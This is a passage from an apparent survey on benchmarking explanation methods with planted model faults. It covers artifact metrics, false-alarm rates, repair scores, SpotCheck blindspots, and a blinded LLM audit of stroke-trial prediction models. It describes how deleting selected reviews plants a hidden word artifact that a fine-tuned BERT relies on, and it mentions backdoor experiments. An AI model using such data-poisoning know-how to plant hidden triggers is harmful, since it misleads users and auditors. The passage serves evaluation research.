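A benchmark first needs evidence that each model has the fault. Otherwise, a method could be penalized for missing a fault that isn't there. Idahl and colleagues suggest comparing a model trained on the altered data with one trained on the original data. If the first model learned to rely on the artifact, it should do substantially worse than the second on the original data.

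Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, tried to plant one to three faults in each of 90 models trained on photographs, but only 65 models learned all of their intended faults. Without a check that the models had learned the faults, even a perfect method could have found every intended fault in at most 72% of the models.

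Label reassignment gives a stronger guarantee that the model relies on the planted artifact, but it makes the original task partly or entirely unlearnable. Experimenters who want to keep the task intact have to measure reliance after training.

### A fault made by deleting data

Many planted artifacts are easy to see in the raw data, so a person can find the fault without an explanation. Idahl and colleagues describe film reviews in which researchers had added the word "text" to every positive review and "video" to every negative one. This made the sentences ungrammatical, so anyone who read several would probably notice. A natural-looking artifact removes this clue and makes the result more likely to carry over to real data, where ungrammatical sentences like these are rare.

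They describe an artifact $d$ in a text dataset $X$ by three quantities. If $X^d$ is the set of examples that contain the artifact, then

$$a_d=|X^d|,\qquad p_d=\frac{\max_{c}\,|\{x\in X^d : y=c\}|}{a_d},\qquad c_d=\frac{a_d}{|X|}$$

Here $y$ is the label of example $x$, and $c$ runs over the classes. The applicability $a_d$ is the number of affected examples. The productivity $p_d$ is the share of affected examples that have the most common label among them, which is how often a model would be right on those examples if it used only the artifact. The coverage $c_d$ is the affected share of the whole dataset.

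Instead of inserting a word, they deleted every negative review that contained the word "movie". Each remaining review was a real sentence, but "movie" now appeared only in positive ones. They then fine-tuned BERT on these data. On test reviews that contained "movie", its accuracy was 47.5%, about what guessing would achieve, although the word affected less than 3.3% of the data. (They call this figure the applicability, but by their own formulas it is the coverage.)

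Such a fault is hard to notice from overall accuracy. If the model would otherwise get 90% of all reviews right, the drop on 3.3% of them lowers the total by only 1.4 percentage points. If the test data came from the same incomplete source, accuracy wouldn't drop, because the data would contain no negative reviews with the word.

The deleted reviews are also useful for checking reliance, because they supply the counterexamples that *UNMASK* needs.

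The same approach would work for the knee X-rays. If healthy and arthritic patients' images both sometimes have a hospital tag, the experimenter can delete the tagged images of healthy patients. The experimenter doesn't have to draw anything on the X-rays, and the resulting fault resembles one caused by a hospital sending only its sick patients to be scanned. But the experimenter can use only features that the data already contain, and has to know which examples contain them.

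### A range of strengths

Deletion also makes it easy to vary a fault's strength. Suppose that 60 of 1,000 reviews contain "movie", half of them positive:

| Negative "movie" reviews deleted | Applicability | Productivity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 0.50 | 6.0% |
| 20 of 30 | 40 | 0.75 | 4.1% |
| All 30 | 30 | 1.00 | 3.1% |

In the second row, the word is a useful but unreliable clue, as the copyright tag on horse pictures might be if some other pictures had it too. A benchmark that plants only faults like the one in the last row can make a method look generally reliable when it finds only strong signals. Denain and Steinhardt showed how much detection can differ between stark and subtle anomalies.

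Weak faults are harder to verify because a model may not learn them. Idahl and colleagues note that this also depends on the model's design, since a model that only counts words can't learn an artifact based on word positions. Keeping only the models that clearly learned the artifact removes some of the weak faults, so the benchmark should report how many models it excluded at each fault strength.

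### A user who has to choose what to look at

Participants shouldn't be told what the fault is or that there is one, and they shouldn't be given a list of eight options to choose from. Any of these hints lets them recognize the fault instead of having to discover it. Some hint is unavoidable, because a request to inspect a model suggests that something may be wrong with it, but including sound models at least keeps participants from assuming that every model is faulty.

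The choice of examples can reveal as much as a written hint. Idahl and colleagues show explanations of two reviews that contain "movie", where the fault is easy to notice, and two that don't, where it is invisible.

If each review has a 3.3% chance of containing the word, a random sample of $n$ includes at least one affected review with probability

$$1-(1-0.033)^n$$

A user who looks at 20 reviews has about a 49% chance of seeing at least one that shows the fault, so about half of all users would see no sign of it, however good the explanations are. They would need 90 reviews for a 95% chance. A single highlighted "movie" may not seem suspicious, and the chance of seeing at least two such reviews among 20 is only 14%.

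A benchmark should therefore give participants the whole dataset and limited time, or let the method choose the examples. LIME's submodular pick and the clustering of heat maps could then get credit for showing users affected examples.

### Models without a planted fault

A detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate. Suppose that a user with some explanation method flags 90% of faulty models and 20% of sound ones. If a share $\pi$ of all models is faulty, the share of flagged models that really are faulty is

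$$\frac{0.9\,\pi}{0.9\,\pi+0.2\,(1-\pi)}$$

For 1,000 models this gives:

| | Half are faulty | One in fifty is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty models | 500 | 20 |
| Faulty models flagged | 450 | 18 |
| Sound models flagged | 100 | 196 |
| Share of flagged models that are faulty | 82% | 8% |

Many experiments use equal numbers of faulty and sound models, and some use only faulty ones. The method in the example would look good in either case. But if only one in fifty models were faulty, the method's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 20% to about 1.8% for even half of its alarms to be correct.

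Nobody knows the right value of $\pi$. Faults of some kind are evidently common, but reliance on one particular tag may be rare. The work needed to check a false alarm also matters. If an engineer can test a suspicion in a minute by removing the tag from a few X-rays, 196 false alarms are a nuisance, but the method is still usable. If each test requires new data from another hospital, that many false alarms are a reason to abandon the method.

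### Baselines and repairs

A benchmark needs a simple baseline so that an explanation method doesn't get credit for what the user could have learned without it. Kim and colleagues included random maps and an edge detector, which are suitable baselines when a program scores the maps. When people look for the fault, the benchmark also needs a comparison group that has the same amount of time and a simpler tool, such as a list of the model's errors.

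Finally, a benchmark can score the repaired model, as *Explanations are a Means to an End* proposes. Two of the set-ups Idahl and colleagues describe include a repair. In one, users remove features or mark those the model should ignore, and the score is the change in test performance after retraining. In the other, users look for wrong training labels, and the score is the number they find and the improvement from correcting them.

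A raw change in accuracy is hard to compare across faults. One possible solution is to divide it by the largest improvement available:

$$R=\frac{A_{\text{repaired}}-A_{\text{faulty}}}{A_{\text{normal}}-A_{\text{faulty}}}$$

Each $A$ is the accuracy on affected test examples. In the "movie" case, $A_{\text{faulty}}$ is 47.5%. If a normal model scored 90% and the repaired one 80%, $R$ would be 0.76.

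The score also has to cover the rest of the data, because repairs can cause new problems. Plumb and colleagues cite work in which techniques that fixed one weakness often made the model worse on others. The score also depends on the repair technique, since a user may identify the fault correctly but have no good way to remove it. Delzer and Bender compare such techniques, including several that use explanations. Giving every group the same technique would separate the value of the explanation from that of the repair.

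### A blinded audit of clinical models

*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026) meets several of these requirements. Liu and Yang used data from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries. For each of two outcomes, death and "death or dependency" within six months, they trained a logistic regression, a neural network, gradient-boosted trees and an explainable boosting machine. The last two build their predictions from many small steps.

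They kept these eight models as clean ones and made three flawed copies of each by changing the output. If $f(x)$ is the predicted log-odds for patient $x$, the flawed model is $f'(x)=f(x)+\delta(x)$. The flaws were of three kinds:

- An under-predicted subgroup has $\delta=-1$ for patients who meet two or three conditions. A patient in this group whose predicted risk should be 50% gets 27%.
- A reversed risk factor has $\delta(x)=-2\,(f(x)-f(x_{\text{ref}}))$, where $x_{\text{ref}}$ is the same patient with that factor at its normal value. If drowsiness should add 0.5 to the log-odds, it now subtracts 0.5.
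- An implausible step adds or subtracts 1 above some cut point, such as an age of 69.

The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model that could query each model for predictions but could not see its internals. It audited each of the 32 models three times. Liu and Yang fixed the plan, the answer key and the judging rules before the first run, and a program judged the audits.

The auditor found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs and listed it first in 68 of them. All three misses were on the same model, which had the smallest of the reversal flaws. Because the three runs on each model always agreed on whether the flaw was found, the effective sample is 24 models, which gives a 95% interval of 80% to 99% for the detection rate.

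A script without a language model found all 24 flaws. Liu and Yang wrote it knowing the three kinds of flaw, and gave it a list of established risk factors that the language model didn't receive. An earlier version had found no planted subgroups in a trial on simulated outcomes, so they revised it before the first audit. None of the script's 45 reports failed the later check, but this is weak evidence because the script used the same measures as the check. The comparison still shows that this test doesn't require a language model if the developer knows what to look for.

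Testing the auditor on clean models revealed a weakness that the detection rate would not have shown. The auditor listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on clean models, and it listed more problems on average for clean models (17.3) than for flawed ones (10.0). Across all models, a program could check 1,089 of the reports, and 60% of those failed the check. Liu and Yang had expected at most 10% to fail. A later analysis showed that most of the failed reports described something real but smaller than the rule required, while 15% of all checkable reports described something that wasn't in the model.

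A user might take only the first problem on each list seriously. That problem was the planted flaw in 68 of 72 runs on flawed models (94%), and it passed the check in 6 of 24 runs on clean ones (25%). If those rates held and one in fifty models had a flaw like these, only about 7% of such alarms would be correct. This is nearly the situation in the table above.

However, "clean" only means that nobody planted a flaw. A report that passed the check described a real step or subgroup in the model, which a doctor might well want corrected. The false-alarm rate on models trained on real data therefore depends on which irregularities the experimenter counts as faults.

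The audit was still unrealistic in several ways. Most of the planted flaws were large. The instructions didn't mention planted flaws, but they defined a problem as one of three types that matched them, so the auditor knew what kinds of fault to look for. No person took part, and nobody repaired a model. The experimenters added the flaws to the output instead of producing them through training. This made reliance certain, but a method that inspects weights or training data would have had nothing to find.

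### Complete knowledge of a model's blindspots

Plumb and colleagues study blindspot discovery methods, which show where an image classifier fails but not why. A blindspot is a set of images that share a describable feature and on which the classifier does much worse than on the rest. The methods group similar images and return the groups with many errors.

Their framework, SpotCheck, generates pictures of simple shapes and trains a network to detect whether a picture contains a square. To create a blindspot, the researchers give the wrong label to every training picture with a certain combination of features, such as a square together with an orange circle. They varied the number of blindspots from one to three and defined each by five to seven features. The networks were correct about 99% of the time outside the blindspots and almost never inside them.

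Since the researchers know every blindspot, they can count both misses and false reports. Let $\hat\Psi$ be a group of images that a method returns and $\Psi$ a true blindspot. The group belongs to the blindspot if

$$\frac{|\hat\Psi\cap\Psi|}{|\hat\Psi|}\ge 0.8$$

A method has found a blindspot if the groups that belong to it together cover at least 80% of the blindspot's images. For example, "zebras with people" and "zebras without people" would together count as finding "zebras". The discovery rate is the share of blindspots found, and the false discovery rate is the share of groups that belong to no blindspot.

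The researchers also planted blindspots in networks trained on photographs from COCO, a large public collection, with both thresholds lowered to 0.5:

| Method | Discovery rate, shapes | False discovery rate, shapes | Discovery rate, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 |

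All four methods did much worse on photographs despite the easier criterion, which supports the view that passing an artificial test proves little. But the results also weaken the claim that a method that fails an easy test will fail a realistic one. Spotlight did better than Domino on shapes but much worse on photographs, partly because Domino represents images with CLIP, which learned from material more like photographs than drawn shapes. A developer who had rejected Domino for its results on shapes would have lost the better tool for photographs.

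Other findings held in both settings. The methods generally found a smaller share of the blindspots when a model had several, and most methods had more trouble with narrowly defined ones. A benchmark with a single planted fault is therefore likely to overestimate how well the methods work.

The low false discovery rates warrant some caution because the researchers had to leave out the cases in which a method found nothing. Every network also had at least one blindspot, so the rates don't show how often a method would report a blindspot in a model that has none. PlaneSpot, which performed best in both settings, is the researchers' own method. They also say it is unclear whether blindspots created by wrong labels resemble natural ones.

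### Checking what people conclude

A later experiment from the same group uses no planted faults. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 participants groups of images chosen by Domino, PlaneSpot or a simple baseline that picked the model's errors at random. For each group, participants described where they thought the model did badly. One description might be that it misses stop signs in snow.

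The researchers then searched for images that matched each description, labelled up to 40 by hand, and measured the model's accuracy on them. If $D$ contains all images of an object and $\Phi$ those that match the description, the description is correct when

$$\mathrm{acc}(D)-\mathrm{acc}(\Phi)>\tau$$

With $\tau=0.2$, for instance, the model's accuracy must be more than 20 percentage points lower on the described images.

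Participants were correct more often with the two discovery methods than with random errors. But descriptions that matched more of a group's images were not significantly more likely to be correct, and people often described the same group differently.

A group of errors that share a feature can mislead, as an example from Plumb and colleagues shows. Suppose a model recognises the zebra in 90% of pictures of zebras with people. A discovery method looks for errors, so it may return only the other 10%. The user then sees only wrong predictions, all on pictures of zebras with people, and could easily conclude that the model always fails on such pictures. Testing the model on new pictures of zebras with people would correct this mistake.

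The same procedure could test heat maps or any other explanation, since it only requires a claim about the model in words. Participants were told nothing in advance because there were no known weaknesses to tell them about. However, Johnson and colleagues can only judge the weaknesses that somebody described, so the experiment measures how many claims are correct but not how many faults people missed.

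### When benchmarks rank methods differently

Even a careful benchmark may give results that hold only for its own kind of fault. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) examined this for mitigation methods, which try to stop a model from relying on a spurious signal. In earlier published results, the method that ranked best of 22 on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds on misleading backgrounds, ranked second worst on NICO++, another image dataset.

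They propose three criteria for a valid benchmark:

- Ordinary training must produce a model that does clearly worse on some groups of examples than on others. Otherwise there is no fault to mitigate.
- The benchmark must separate the methods, so their accuracies on the worst group have to differ.
- It must rank methods similarly to other benchmarks that pose a similar problem.

For the third criterion they need a measure of how much of a task's difficulty comes from the spurious signal. They train one model normally and one with extra weight on examples from small groups, which discourages it from using the signal. They then compare how well the two predict the labels $Y$ of the worst group's test images $X$:

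$$K=\log\frac{P(Y\mid X,\,M_{\text{reweighted}})}{P(Y\mid X,\,M_{\text{normal}})}$$

A high $K$ means that the signal causes much of the difficulty. $K$ was 1.32 for Waterbirds but −0.47 for NICO++, so the two datasets apparently test different things. ImageNetBG, in which the planted change is also to the background, met none of the three criteria. The standard deviation of the normal model's accuracy across ImageNetBG's groups was only 0.65 percentage points, compared with 12.65 for Waterbirds.

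Bell and colleagues advise developers to calculate $K$ for their own data and choose the method that did best on the most similar benchmark. Following this advice gave the best result on five of eight datasets, including one tie. The gains were often small, and on one dataset the advice gave an accuracy of 72.3%, while averaging over all valid benchmarks would have given 80.0%.

Benchmarks that share an unrealistic feature can also agree with each other and still mislead. Waterbirds and Citybirds scored highest on the third criterion, but the researchers had made Citybirds by giving Waterbirds new backgrounds.

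The criteria require labels that mark which examples contain the spurious signal, and they apply to repairs, not to explanations. But researchers could use the same checks on tests of explanation methods. Backdoor experiments would be a good place to start, because heat maps looked nearly perfect in one of the experiments described above and mostly no better than an edge detector in another.

### Realism and certainty

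The designs above differ in what they can count:

| Design | Source of the fault | Misses | Wrong reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpotCheck with shapes | Wrong training labels | All | All |
| Planted blindspots in photographs | Wrong training labels | Planted faults only | Cannot be counted |
| Audit of clinical models | Change to the output | Planted flaws only | Depends on a threshold |
| Descriptions checked on new images | Ordinary training | Cannot be counted | All that people write down |

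Complete knowledge is possible in the first row because the researchers drew every picture and could list every feature. With photographs, a model may have weaknesses besides the planted ones, so a report that matches no planted fault could still be correct. Plumb and colleagues therefore do not calculate a false discovery rate for photographs. The deletion tests also showed how hard it is to remove a feature cleanly from natural data, and *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) uses synthetic data for this reason.

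Real faults are difficult to collect, even when they are programming errors, which are easier to document than spurious signals. Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues (2024), in *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, examined five benchmarks of mistakes programmers had made when building neural networks. They required that the faulty code, the correction and the training data all match the original report, and that the data be realistic. Only 47 of 305 faults met all of these conditions. After relaxing the conditions on data for one type of fault, they tried to reproduce 90 faults and succeeded with 49.

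A benchmark can also include both real and planted faults. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (2024) tests tools that look for programming faults on nine real cases from an online forum and on artificial ones from a program that imitates real mistakes. A similar mixture for explanation methods would show directly whether those that find planted faults also find real ones. However, nine real cases are too few for a precise answer. If a method found six of them, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would be about 35% to 88%.
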